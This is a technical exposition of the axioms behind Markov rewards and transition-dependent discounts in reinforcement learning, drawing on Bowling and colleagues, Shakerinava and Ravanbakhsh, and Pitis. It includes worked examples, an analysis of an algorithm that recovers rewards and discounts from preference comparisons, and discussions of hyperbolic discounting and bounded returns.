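The algebra also doesn't require discounts to be at most 1. Bowling and colleagues include that limit in their axiom, but in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis had earlier allowed discounts above 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run.

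The equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h) does not require continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* drops continuity and assumes temporal γ-indifference with one constant γ. Utilities and rewards then become lists of numbers in order of priority, rather than single numbers, but they still satisfy the equation. Temporal γ-indifference therefore makes the reward depend on a single transition, with or without continuity.

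### From the equation to the discounted sum

The theorem describes a history from the front: one transition, then the rest. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)u(t₂t₃)

= r(t₁) + γ(t₁)[r(t₂) + γ(t₂)u(t₃)]

= r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

The last line uses u(t₃) = r(t₃). The same steps work for any finite length and give the sum in Assumption 3. A policy's value over n steps is therefore the expected utility of the lottery it produces, so ranking policies by this value gives the same order as the goal.

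We can also compare this reward with the history-dependent reward from the previous section, which was the change in utility when t comes at the end of a history. If h consists of t₁, …, tₙ, the sum gives

u(h·t) − u(h) = γ(t₁)γ(t₂)…γ(tₙ)r(t).

The past now affects these changes in utility only through the product of the discounts so far. To compute them, an agent has to remember just that one number, however long its history. It doesn't need even that number to choose its next action, because the product multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same amount. A positive product leaves the order of those futures unchanged, and if the product is zero, nothing the agent does from then on affects its utility. The agent may still need to remember past observations to predict its environment.

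### Work and sleep

Suppose there are only two transitions, work and sleep, with these rewards and discounts:

| Transition | Reward r | Discount γ |
|---|---|---|
| work | 2 | 0.9 |
| sleep | 1 | 0.5 |

The two orders of work and sleep have different utilities:

u(work, sleep) = 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9

u(sleep, work) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0

Moving work ahead of sleep adds 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, because sleep no longer discounts the reward for work. It also subtracts 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, because work now discounts the reward for sleep. The net gain is 0.9 whatever happens afterwards, since the two discounts have the same product in either order.

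Sleeping and then working is worth 2, the same as working once, because sleep adds 1 and halves the 2 that follows. The equation implies that putting the same transition in front of both histories preserves this tie. If that transition is work, the first history becomes working, sleeping and working again, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.8, and the second becomes working twice, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8.

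To check the axiom itself, let t be work, A sleep and B the empty history. Since γ(work) = 0.9, the two probabilities are 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 53% and 47%. The first lottery gives work followed by sleep with the larger probability, and nothing otherwise. Its expected utility is

(1/1.9) × 2.9 + (0.9/1.9) × 0 = 2.9/1.9.

The second lottery gives work alone with the larger probability, and sleep alone otherwise. Its expected utility is

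(1/1.9) × 2 + (0.9/1.9) × 1 = 2.9/1.9.

Both are about 1.53, so the person is indifferent, as the axiom requires. The same discount must also give indifference for other pairs. If t is still work, but A is work and B is sleep, the first lottery is worth (3.8 + 0.9 × 1)/1.9 and the second is worth (2.9 + 0.9 × 2)/1.9, which both equal 4.7/1.9. With a discount of 0.5 for work in the first check, the two sides would be 2.9/1.5 and 2.5/1.5, so the person would not be indifferent.

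### How much freedom is left?

By the theorem, once u(ε) = 0, the only change we can make to u without changing the preferences is to multiply it by a positive number a. Since r(t) = u(t), this multiplies every reward by a, and it leaves the discount unchanged. Rewards of 20 for work and 10 for sleep would express the same preferences as 2 and 1.

The discounts don't change at all. For any history h with u(h) different from 0, the equation gives

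γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)] / u(h),

and a cancels out. For work, with h as sleep, this is (2.9 − 2)/1 = 0.9 in the original unit and (29 − 20)/10 = 0.9 in the new one. A designer who accepts the axioms therefore can't choose the discount separately for convenience, because her preferences have already fixed it.

Adding the same number to every reward, unlike multiplying, can change the goal. If we subtract 5 from both rewards in the example, work has reward −3 and sleep has reward −4. Work followed by sleep is now worth −3 − 0.9 × 4 = −6.6, and sleep followed by work is worth −4 − 0.5 × 3 = −5.5, so the preference between the two orders has reversed. With a constant discount, subtracting 5 from each reward would lower the total of every history of a given length by the same amount, which would leave the ranking of policies intact. But it would still make a single hour of work worse than the empty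 history, when before it was better.

This uniqueness is consistent with the marathon runner example, where additional rewards and penalties for training left her best plan unchanged, because keeping the best plan is a weaker requirement than keeping the whole ranking of lotteries. The additions can change the order of two finite training histories that leave her at different speeds, and under the theorem this is a change of goal.

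γ is not unique if a person is indifferent between all histories, an exception that Bowling and colleagues do not mention. Every utility is then 0, so every reward is also 0. Any discount function satisfies the axiom in this case, because there are no differences in utility for it to scale.

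## How can the reward and the discount be recovered from an agent's choices?

The Markov Reward Theorem guarantees that suitable rewards and discounts exist, but a designer needs their actual values to use them. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for finding these values by comparing pairs of lotteries. If there are six transitions, each with a reward and a discount, then twelve numbers determine the utility of every history, so a few comparisons involving very short histories are enough to find them.

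### From comparisons to numbers

The algorithm uses only the empty history ε, each single transition t, and each doubled transition t·t, which is t twice in a row. It has five steps:

1. Sort these histories from worst to best.
2. For each history h, find its break-even probability q(h). This is the chance of the best history at which a lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as h.
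3. Subtract the break-even probability of ε, so that u(h) = q(h) − q(ε).
4. Set r(t) = u(t).
5. Compute γ(t) from u(t) and u(t·t).

The continuity axiom guarantees that a break-even probability exists, and we can find it by repeated halving. Take the person whose rewards for work and sleep are 2 and 1 and whose discounts are 0.9 and 0.5. Her best history on the list is work-work and her worst is the empty history, ε. We first ask whether she prefers one hour of work to a lottery with a 50% chance of work-work and a 50% chance of ε. She prefers the hour of work, so we raise the chance of work-work to 75%, and now she prefers the lottery. The break-even probability is therefore between 50% and 75%, so we try 62.5% next. Each question halves the interval, and after ten questions it is less than 0.001 wide.

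We already have a formula for the discount that works with any history h of nonzero utility:

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t)) / u(h).

The algorithm uses t itself as h, which gives

γ(t) = (u(t·t) − u(t)) / u(t).

In other words, the discount is what the second occurrence of t adds, as a fraction of what the first one added. For work and sleep, the procedure finds these values:

| History | Utility in the original units | Break-even probability |
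|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| sleep | 1 | 0.263 |
| sleep-sleep | 1.5 | 0.395 |
| work | 2 | 0.526 |
| work-work | 3.8 | 1 |

Up to rounding, the discount for work is (1 − 0.526)/0.526 = 0.9, and the discount for sleep is (0.395 − 0.263)/0.263 = 0.5. The rewards are 0.526 for work and 0.263 for sleep, which are 2 and 1 in a different unit.

Here the subtraction in step 3 changes nothing, because ε is the worst history and has a break-even probability of 0. Adding a third transition, commuting, with reward −1 and discount 0.8 makes commuting twice the worst history, with utility −1.8. The range from worst to best is then 5.6 in the original units. The break-even probability is 0.321 for ε and 0.143 for one commute. Subtracting the probability for ε gives commuting once a reward of −0.179 and commuting twice a utility of −0.321. The discount is −0.321/−0.179 − 1, which is again 0.8.

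### What the person has to compare

These questions are hypothetical, and watching what she does would not answer them all. An observer who sees how she spends a fixed two hours never sees her choose between those two hours and nothing at all. If her discount is constant, adding the same number to every reward leaves all her choices between policies unchanged, so the zero point has to be found from the comparisons with ε rather than from her behaviour.

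Some doubled transitions could never happen. For example, a chess player would have to say how good it would be to deliver checkmate twice in a row. She needs an answer because the theorem assumes preferences over all finite histories, including those that no environment would produce. If she cares only about the game, she can answer that the second checkmate adds nothing, and the formula then gives the first checkmate a discount of 0.

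### The cost and the printed listing

According to Bowling and colleagues, sorting takes on the order of n log n steps and finding the break-even probabilities takes on the order of n, where n is twice the number of transitions. Sorting therefore takes the larger share of the steps as n grows. These estimates treat the desired precision as fixed. With six transitions, the list contains 13 different histories. A standard merge sort needs at most 37 comparisons to order them, and asking ten questions about each history other than the best and the worst adds another 110.

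The full sort is unnecessary, because the later steps use only the best and worst histories, and a single pass through the list would find those. Without the sort, the number of questions grows only in proportion to n. But n can be enormous. A camera with 1,000 black-and-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images, so nobody could ask about each of them even once. The algorithm is efficient in the number of transitions, but this helps only when there are few of them or when something else is known about how their rewards are related.

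Line 11 of the listing in the conference proceedings gives the discount as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, the formula derived above. The loop containing that line also runs over ε, where the ratio is 0/0, so an implementation has to skip ε.

The other two routines in the listing have more serious mistakes. The search for break-even probabilities starts by giving the worst history a probability of 1. If the history being measured is better, the routine multiplies that probability by 3/2, giving 1.5, when it should lower it. Even with the direction corrected, each step changes the probability by half its current value, so the steps don't shrink as they would in a binary search. The sorting routine can also run forever. Given the list "sleep, work", it compares both items with sleep, puts both in the upper group because neither is worse than sleep, and then calls itself on the same list. Implementing the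 standard merge sort and binary search described in the accompanying text avoids both problems.

### Transitions with zero reward

The formula fails if u(t) = 0. Suppose waiting has reward 0 and discount 0.8. Then waiting once, waiting twice and ε are all equally good, and the formula gives 0/0. Zero rewards are common in practice. In chess, every move before the end has reward 0, so the formula would leave the discount undefined for almost every move.

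To find the discount for waiting, we return to the general formula and put waiting before a history h with nonzero utility. If h is work, waiting and then working has utility 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the original units, so the discount is 1.6/2 = 0.8. On the scale from ε to work-work, the same calculation is 0.421/0.526, which also gives 0.8.

A suitable h always exists unless the person is indifferent between all histories. The utility of any history is a discounted sum of the rewards of its transitions, so if each transition had utility 0 on its own, every history would too. We can therefore measure the individual transitions first, choose one with nonzero utility to use as h, and put each transition in front of it. This requires one history of length two for each transition, as the doubled transitions do, so the repair needs almost no extra measurements.

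In an earlier version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues used the general formula with the best single transition as h. That choice doesn't always work either. If a robot gets −1 for every step it spends in a maze, the best item on the list of single transitions and ε is ε, so the denominator is 0. The earlier algorithm also sorted and measured every ordered pair of transitions, although the formula uses only the pairs that end in h. With 100 transitions, that is 10,000 pairs instead of 100. Its listing also set the units for single transitions and for pairs separately, so even with perfect break-even probabilities it would return the wrong discounts, about 0.3 for work and 0.2 for sleep.

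### How errors grow

Even when the formula is defined, a utility close to zero makes the estimated discount sensitive to small errors. If we overestimate the break-even probability of work by 0.01, its estimated discount falls from 0.9 to 0.865. This lowers the estimated utility of a very long run of work by about a quarter, because the discount affects every later step.

The same error distorts the estimated discount far more when the transition's own utility is close to zero. Suppose a short break has utility 0.02 on the scale from ε to work-work, and its discount is 0.9, so two breaks have utility 0.038. If we measure the utility of one break as 0.03, the estimated discount is 0.038/0.03 − 1, or about 0.27. If we measure it as 0.01, the estimate is 2.8, which violates the axiom.

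In general, suppose ε is the worst history, so that its break-even probability is exact, and every other one may be off by a small amount δ. The error in the discount can then reach roughly

(2 + γ(t))δ / |u(t)|.

With another history h as the reference, the denominator becomes |u(h)|, so it is better to choose an h whose utility is far from zero, even when u(t) is not exactly zero. With the short break before work, measuring the break as 0.03 gives an estimated discount of 0.88, and measuring it as 0.01 gives 0.92.

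One extreme outcome can make all the other measurements difficult. Suppose we add a crash with reward −1,000 and discount 0 to work and sleep. The crash becomes the worst history, and the break-even probabilities of ε, sleep and work become 0.996, 0.997 and 0.998. A person who can't tell a 99.7% chance from a 99.8% chance can't give useful answers on this scale. It is better to measure work and sleep without the crash, then search separately for the probability at which a lottery between work-work and a crash is as good as ε. The estimate for the crash may still be poor, but it no longer affects the estimates for work and sleep.

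If a program always answers consistently, the algorithm can reach any precision, since each further question halves the interval. People answer less precisely and may change their minds between questions, which the algorithm does not account for.

### Checking the axioms

Bowling and colleagues intend the algorithm for a preference relation "known to satisfy Axioms 1-5", and it does little to check that the relation satisfies them. For each transition, it measures two utilities and calculates the reward and the discount from them, which leaves no extra measurement to check the results against.

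Only some violations still show up in the result. For the goal of pressing a key exactly once, the algorithm returns the forbidden discount of −1 for pressing. But suppose the person in the work and sleep example gives the same answers as before about everything on the list, and also finds sleep much more valuable after work, so that work followed by sleep has utility 4.2. That history isn't on the list, so the algorithm returns the same rewards and discounts as before. An agent that maximises them over two hours will work for both, with a calculated utility of 3.8, even though she would prefer it to work and then sleep.

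We can detect the violation with one more comparison. According to the recovered numbers, work followed by sleep should have utility 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.263 = 0.763, so we offer her a choice between that history and a lottery with a 76.3% chance of work-work and a 23.7% chance of nothing. If she satisfies all the axioms, she will be indifferent, apart from measurement error. Here she clearly prefers work followed by sleep, so if she satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, she must violate temporal γ-indifference.

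The algorithm can also miss violations of the other four axioms. A sorting routine that finds sleep worse than work, and work worse than work-work, does not need to compare sleep with work-work, so it can miss a cycle. Violations of continuity can go unnoticed too. Suppose a parcel's owner prefers an on-time delivery to a late one, but would accept a late delivery to avoid any chance of a crash, however small. No lottery between "on time" and "crash" is exactly as good as "late". The search still converges to a probability of 1 for "on time", and the algorithm records late and on-time deliveries as equally good.

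No finite number of extra comparisons can prove that temporal γ-indifference holds for all histories. Suppose the first two presses of a key are worth 1 each, but a third makes the whole history worth 0, and waiting changes nothing. Every history of up to two steps fits a reward of 1 for pressing, a reward of 0 for waiting and a discount of 1 for both. An agent maximizing this reward would press the key at every step, and its third press would make the history worth 0. A comparison involving three presses would reveal the problem, but if the hundredth press had this effect instead, no test on histories of fewer than 100 steps would detect it.

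## What fixes the discount, and must it be constant or at most one?

The temporal γ-indifference axiom limits each discount to at most 1, although the Markov Reward Theorem doesn't need that limit. A year before Bowling and colleagues proposed this axiom, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived almost the same equation from an axiom that contains no discount. Comparing the two axioms shows how much of the discount comes from the preferences and how much from the limits an axiom places on it.

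### Preserving the order of futures

The earlier axiom, memorylessness, requires that putting the same transition t in front of two lotteries A and B never changes their order, so A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate it with environments in which the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They argue that the present state should then also contain everything an agent needs to compare futures, so the agent doesn't have to remember how it got there.

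Memorylessness concerns only order, but together with the four expected-utility axioms it produces numbers. Fix a transition t and score each lottery A by u(t·A), its utility with t in front. By memorylessness, these scores rank lotteries exactly as u does. The scores are also expected values, so they are a second utility for the same preferences. Two utilities for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit, which means that

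u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A)

for some number r(t) and some positive multiplier m(t). Taking A to be the empty history shows that r(t) = u(t), as before.

An axiom about the order of preferences can also fix their strengths because it applies to lotteries as well as single histories. In the earlier example, the hot meal was still better than the newspaper after an hour's wait, but a 30% chance of the meal was no longer better than the newspaper. Memorylessness therefore rules out those preferences.

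The argument allows the multiplier to exceed 1. Suppose a violinist gives a concerto a utility of 10 and a finger exercise a utility of 1. Tuning the violin has reward −1 but multiplies the utility of whatever she plays next by 1.5. Tuning and then playing the concerto is worth −1 + 1.5 × 10 = 14, and tuning before the exercise is worth 0.5. Tuning first doesn't change her preferences between the two pieces, or between any lotteries over what she plays, but it increases the difference in utility from 9 to 13.5, which temporal γ-indifference does not allow. The multiplier also magnifies negative utilities. If a botched performance has utility −4, tuning first lowers it to −1 + 1.5 × (−4) = −7.

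### When nothing afterwards matters

Bowling and colleagues present their axiom as a generalisation of memorylessness. They state in Theorem 6.1 that if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, a preference satisfies their five axioms exactly when it satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and memorylessness. This equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0.

Suppose a chess player gives checkmate a discount of 0. For any histories A and B, checkmate followed by A is then as good as checkmate followed by B. Memorylessness implies that A and B must be equally good without the checkmate too. If the player satisfies both axioms, they must therefore be indifferent between all histories, including winning and losing. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't cover this case because, in the direction where it matters, it assumes that γ(t) is positive. The theorem is correct if we exclude discounts of 0.

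The 2022 version of memorylessness avoids this problem because it compares only futures that start from the state in which t ends. After checkmate the game has no more moves, so there are no better and worse futures to keep in order. Bowling and colleagues dropped the states and let any history follow any transition, so a new game can follow a checkmate. Under the old axiom, the player must still care about that new game.

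*Beyond Scalar Rewards* repairs the axiom with an extra clause. For each event, putting it in front of all lotteries either preserves their order or makes them all equally good. The multiplier is zero exactly in the second case. The paper proves this for utilities that may be lists of numbers in order of priority. If continuity is also assumed, the list has a single entry.

In their original forms, neither axiom implies the other, because the violinist satisfies memorylessness but violates temporal γ-indifference, and the chess player does the reverse.

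### Adding rewards without a discount

Many tasks use the plain total of rewards, which requires a multiplier of 1 for every transition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this from a stronger axiom, additivity. Consider these two lotteries, where g is some opening segment of a history:

- g·A with probability p, and C otherwise;
- g·B with probability p, and D otherwise.

Additivity requires that replacing g with any other opening segment in both lotteries does not change their order. Memorylessness is the special case where C and D are the same and the new segment is empty.

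To see why the multiplier must be 1, start from a triviality: a fair coin toss between a history h and the empty history ε is as good as itself. Write it once as "h or ε" and once as "ε or h". Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first item in each, so "t·h or ε" is as good as "t or h". In utilities,

r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h).

If u(h) is not zero, m(t) must be 1. The two tosses are those in temporal γ-indifference when γ(t) = 1 and B is empty, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the two axioms are equivalent in this case.

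A person can satisfy temporal γ-indifference and still violate additivity. Suppose a heavy lunch has reward 2 and a light lunch has reward 1, but the heavy lunch spoils the appetite, so its discount is 0.2, while the light lunch has discount 1. Dinner at a restaurant is worth 5 and dinner at home 4. The heavy lunch is the better lunch and the restaurant is the better dinner, yet together they are worth 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3, less than the 1 + 4 = 5 for the light lunch and dinner at home. Whatever she has for lunch, she prefers the restaurant, as memorylessness requires, but she has to consider dinner when choosing the best lunch, which she wouldn't have to do under additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest testing a task for this kind of independence as a practical check, though they note that passing it does not guarantee additivity.

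A designer who wants discounting can also leave the rewards undiscounted and change the environment so that the process may stop after each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a chance of stopping has the same effect on expected totals as a discount. If the process would otherwise run forever, stopping it with probability 0.1 after each step means that the agent reaches the third reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same factor that a discount of 0.9 would apply. Different stopping probabilities after different transitions can imitate different discounts, but not the violinist's 1.5, because the probability of continuing can't exceed 1. Adding a chance of stopping doesn't change the goal, because it affects how often the agent reaches later rewards but not how good any history is.

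### One discount for every transition

Ordinary discounting requires temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for all transitions. The table shows what each axiom allows when added to the four expected-utility axioms, assuming the person is not indifferent to everything.

| Added axiom | Multiplier for a transition |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | any positive number |
| Memorylessness with the clause for terminal events | zero or any positive number |
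| Temporal γ-indifference | any number from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with a single γ | one number from 0 to 1, shared by all transitions |
| Additivity | 1 |

We can find out whether two transitions s and t share a discount by offering a choice between two fair coin tosses. One gives s·A or t·B, and the other gives s·B or t·A. The first toss is better by

½[γ(s) − γ(t)][u(A) − u(B)].

If A and B are not equally good, a person is indifferent between the tosses exactly when the two discounts are equal. Bowling and colleagues prove the indifference when both discounts are 1, and the same algebra works for any shared discount. The person with discounts of 0.9 for work and 0.5 for sleep is not indifferent, because she values a toss between "work, work" and "sleep" at 2.4 and a toss between "work" and "sleep, work" at 2.

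This test is closely related to an objection from economics. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) argues that an earlier outcome can hedge a later payment. Suppose a single flip of a fair coin decides both whether a person wins a prize today and whether she wins one tomorrow. In one arrangement she wins on both days or neither, and in the other she wins on exactly one day. She may well prefer the second because it guarantees her a prize, even if she would be indifferent between tomorrow's two bets on their own.

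A single discount doesn't allow this preference. If a win has reward 10, a loss has reward 0 and the discount is 0.9, both arrangements are worth 9.5. If the discount is instead 0.5 after a win and 1 after a loss, winning twice is worth 15 and winning once is worth 10 on either day. The first arrangement is then worth 7.5 and the second 10, so she prefers the hedge. Transition-dependent discounts can therefore express some of the taste for hedging within expected utility. The economic work instead weakens the axiom and generalises expected utility.

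Discounts can also differ for more ordinary reasons. Bowling and colleagues observe that a constant discount does not describe episodic tasks. In a game that ends, the last move has a discount of 0 even if every other move has a discount of 0.99. Transitions may also take different amounts of time. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* compares discount factors to interest rates, which are higher per year than per month. If someone's patience stays constant at a discount of 0.99 per month, the discount in her reward function must be about 0.89 for a transition that takes a year.

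### Consistency before and after acting

Pitis, who wrote that paper, derived transition-dependent discounts from seven axioms four years before temporal γ-indifference appeared. The preferences are over different objects, called prospects, each of which pairs a state with a policy to follow from then on. Pitis avoids ranking finished courses of events because they leave out what might have happened. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has had a good journey, but it's unclear whether we should judge the journey or the decision. The drawback of prospects is that many of the comparisons are hypothetical, since an agent only chooses among prospects that begin in its current state. Pitis imagines a designer who compares them without knowing which state the agent will be in.

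The first four axioms are a version of the expected-utility axioms. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that differ only in situations that can't arise. The other two concern time:

- Dynamic consistency: before taking an action, the agent prefers to follow it with one policy rather than another exactly when it has the same preference just after taking the action, before learning the result.
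- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to any other has a utility that approaches, as n grows, the utility of following the first policy forever.

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep its preference only until it learns the result. Before boarding a train, a traveller may prefer reading to sleeping on the journey. She must still prefer reading after she boards, while she doesn't know whether the carriage is quiet. If it turns out to be noisy, she may change her mind.

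Dynamic consistency has the same role here as memorylessness. The utilities of plans before the action and their expected utilities after it give the same ranking of lotteries over plans, so they can differ only in zero and unit. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy Π, the utility is therefore

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of Π from the next state),

where Γ(s, a) is positive. Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on past events. Where they do, a designer can satisfy this assumption by splitting states according to the history that led to them.

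Pitis credits several economists with parts of this result. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility over time. One was stationarity, which is similar to memorylessness: a shared beginning does not affect how two sequences compare. Koopmans and most later economists dealt with outcomes that are certain. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 allowed for chance and found the same recursion, but they also assumed that the utility of every sequence stays within fixed bounds, which keeps their discount factors from exceeding 1. Pitis drops this assumption, so individual factors can exceed 1 as long as horizon continuity holds.

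### The cliff example

The seven axioms do not make the factor constant either, and Pitis proves this with an example. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Walking on the low path forever has utility 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. These three numbers fit any constant discount γ below 1, since we can give each path a reward per step equal to (1 − γ) times its number. The conflict appears only when we add plans that combine paths:

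| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Start on the middle path and jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Take one step along the middle path first, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and go down to the low path at once | 70 |
| Take one step along the high path first, then go down | 60 |

With a constant discount, taking one step along a path before doing something else is worth (1 − γ) times the utility of staying on the path forever, plus γ times the utility of doing the other thing at once. If M and H are the utilities of staying forever on the middle and the high path, then

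70 = (1 − γ)M + 80γ

60 = (1 − γ)H + 70γ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 10 = (1 − γ)(M − H) + 10γ, so M − H = 10. Whatever the discount, staying on the middle path forever is 10 better than staying on the high path, when it should be 50 worse. With γ = 0.9, for example, M is −20 and H is −30.

Using a separate discount for each step removes the conflict. One step along the middle path lowers the utility of the plan from 80 to 70, which is an eighth of the way towards 0, so the discount for that step is 7/8. One step along the high path lowers it from 70 to 60, which is half of the way towards 50, so the discount is 1/2. The rewards are 0 for the middle step and 25 for the high step.

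The numbers are invented, and nothing about walking on a cliff explains why a step on the high path should make the future count for less. The example shows only that an agent can satisfy all seven axioms without having a constant discount. The spoiled appetite and the end of a chess game are better reasons to think that real goals lack one.

A small change to the cliff shows how a factor above 1 can be harmless. Suppose the agent slips from the high path to the middle path half of the time when it tries to stay up, and the factor for trying is 1.2. If it slips, it jumps to the low path, which is worth 80 from the middle. The utility X of trying to stay on the high path satisfies

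X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80),

so X = 182.5. The agent has only half a chance of staying up, which reduces the effective factor for X to 0.6. The total would be infinite if the agent never slipped, but this has probability zero.

A designer who cares only about the best policy can still use a constant discount. Pitis proves that if the agent has an optimal policy, then for any γ below 1 there is a reward under which that policy is optimal and has the correct utility. In the original cliff example with γ = 0.9, this reward gives the best plans from the low, middle and high paths their correct utilities of 100, 80 and 70. But it values never leaving the middle path at −20 and never leaving the high path at −30, so an agent that failed to find the best plan and had to choose between these two would wrongly choose the middle path. The reward also depends on the best utilities attainable in a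 particular environment, so a designer would have to recalculate it for another cliff. A constant discount is not enough for the stricter requirement of Bowling and colleagues, that the reward and the goal agree on every comparison.

### Choosing γ in advance

Sometimes the designer has already chosen a constant γ for adding up rewards, and the goal is a preference over the resulting total, or return. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, adapt temporal γ-indifference to this case. Instead of putting a transition in front of a history, their axiom multiplies the return by γ, which is what one step of delay with no reward would do to it. The axiom requires a number α, above 0 and at most 1, by which this delay scales every preference between returns. If we set the utility of a zero return to 0, the axiom means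 that

u(γx) = αu(x)

for every return x.

If utility is the return itself, α equals γ. But suppose each further gain matters less, so that the utility of a positive return is its square root, and let γ be 0.81. A return of 100 has utility 10. One step of delay reduces the return to 81 and its utility to 9, so α is 0.9. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn such a goal into an ordinary reward problem with discount α, under some technical conditions and provided that the agent keeps a record of its past rewards. In this example, the agent would discount by 0.9 even though the designer chose 0.81.

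Some goals have no suitable α. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer wants the return to exceed 10 but doesn't care by how much. A delay turns a return of 20 into 18, still a success, so α would have to be 1, but it turns a return of 11 into 9.9, a failure, so α would have to be 0.

### Hyperbolic discounting

All the discounts so far depend on what happens in a transition, but not on when it happens. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists and psychologists use to describe human impatience, makes weights depend on the delay itself. In a simple version, a reward that arrives after k steps has weight 1/(1 + k), so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

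Suppose a person can have a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. We then put empty steps, with no reward, in front of both options:

| Empty steps in front | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

She prefers the smaller reward at first, is indifferent after one empty step, and prefers the larger reward after two. This violates memorylessness, because adding the same empty steps before both options changes which one she prefers. It also violates temporal γ-indifference, because no single discount for an empty step fits both rewards. The first empty step reduces the utility of the smaller reward by half, from 2 to 1, but that of the larger reward by only a third, from 1.5 to 1.

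Letting the discount vary by transition doesn't help, since every empty step is the same transition. If weights depend only on delay, the axiom requires each weight to be the same fraction of the one before it, which is ordinary discounting. Bowling and colleagues write that they do not specifically address hyperbolic discounting, but this calculation shows that their axiom excludes it.

Whether hyperbolic discounting is irrational depends on when the person starts counting. Suppose she prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, an example Bowling and colleagues also use. With the weights above, counted in days, the two options are worth about 1.08 and 0.99. If she restarts the count every morning, then on day 100 she compares $100 at once, worth 100, with $110 tomorrow, worth 55. She takes the $100 and abandons her plan. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

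If she always counts from the first day, she keeps to her plan. On day 100 the two options are still worth 0.99 and 1.08, so she waits. Her single ranking of whole histories satisfies all four expected-utility axioms and violates only the fifth axiom. To follow it, she needs to remember only how many days have passed. Under memorylessness the two ways of counting would always agree, because earlier events would not affect how she ranks what comes next.

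Pitis cites a 2002 review of the evidence on human choices by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the discounted model "has little empirical support". Pitis replies that people regularly violate standards of rationality, so the finding does not invalidate discounting as a standard. This reply is reasonable for the person who restarts her count and undoes her own plans. It is much weaker for the person who counts from the first day, because she carries out every plan she makes and differs from an ordinary discounter only in caring about the date.

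## Is the reward bounded, and is the total bounded?

A reward is bounded if its absolute value never exceeds some fixed number, and the total is bounded if the absolute value of every history's utility stays within one fixed number. An agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount of 1 has a bounded reward, but its total after n steps is n. Every history is finite and so has finite utility, but the total is unbounded because histories can be arbitrarily long.

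### Where a bound on the reward comes from

With finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many transitions, so the reward takes finitely many values and is bounded by the largest of their absolute values, r_max. For the person with rewards of 2 for work and 1 for sleep, r_max is 2. The bound follows from finiteness alone, without the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward as a real-valued function and state no bound.

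Suppose instead that an agent sees a whole number n on a screen, with no upper limit, and that seeing n has reward n and discount 0.9. Suppose also that a history's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards, and that lotteries are ranked by expected utility. The second half of the proof of the Markov Reward Theorem shows that this ranking satisfies all five axioms, even though its rewards are unbounded. Adding an unlimited step counter to a robot's observations also creates infinitely many transitions, so the rewards are no longer guaranteed to be bounded.

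If the total is bounded, the reward is too, even with infinitely many possible transitions, because the reward r(t) for a transition t is the utility of the history that consists of t alone. The converse is false, since an agent that earns 1 at every step has a bounded reward but a total that grows without limit.

### When the total is bounded

If there are finitely many transitions, each with a discount from 0 to 1, the total is bounded exactly when every transition with a discount of 1 has a reward of 0.

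If γ(t) = 1 and r(t) is not 0, then n repetitions of t have a utility of n·r(t), which is unbounded as n grows.

For the other direction, suppose every transition with a discount of 1 has a reward of 0. Such a transition changes nothing, since u(t·h) = 0 + 1 × u(h). We can therefore delete all of them from a history without changing its utility. The transitions that remain have discounts below 1, and because there are finitely many, one of these discounts is the largest. Call it γ_max. The utility of the shortened history is then at most

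r_max(1 + γ_max + γ_max² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ_max)

in absolute value. If we have deleted every transition, the utility is 0.

For work and sleep, with discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the bound is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Ten hours of work are worth about 13.0 and fifty hours about 19.9, so the total approaches 20 but never reaches it. The total is also bounded for the person who is happy to postpone her holidays. An ordinary week has a discount of 1 but a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the total. A week of holiday has a reward of 0.6 and a discount of 2/3, so no number of holidays is worth more than 0.6/(1 − 2/3) = 1.8.

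When the discount is near 1, small changes in it change the bound a lot. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis notes that raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 makes an endless stream of equal rewards over 10% more valuable. For a reward of 1 per step, the value rises from 100 to about 111.

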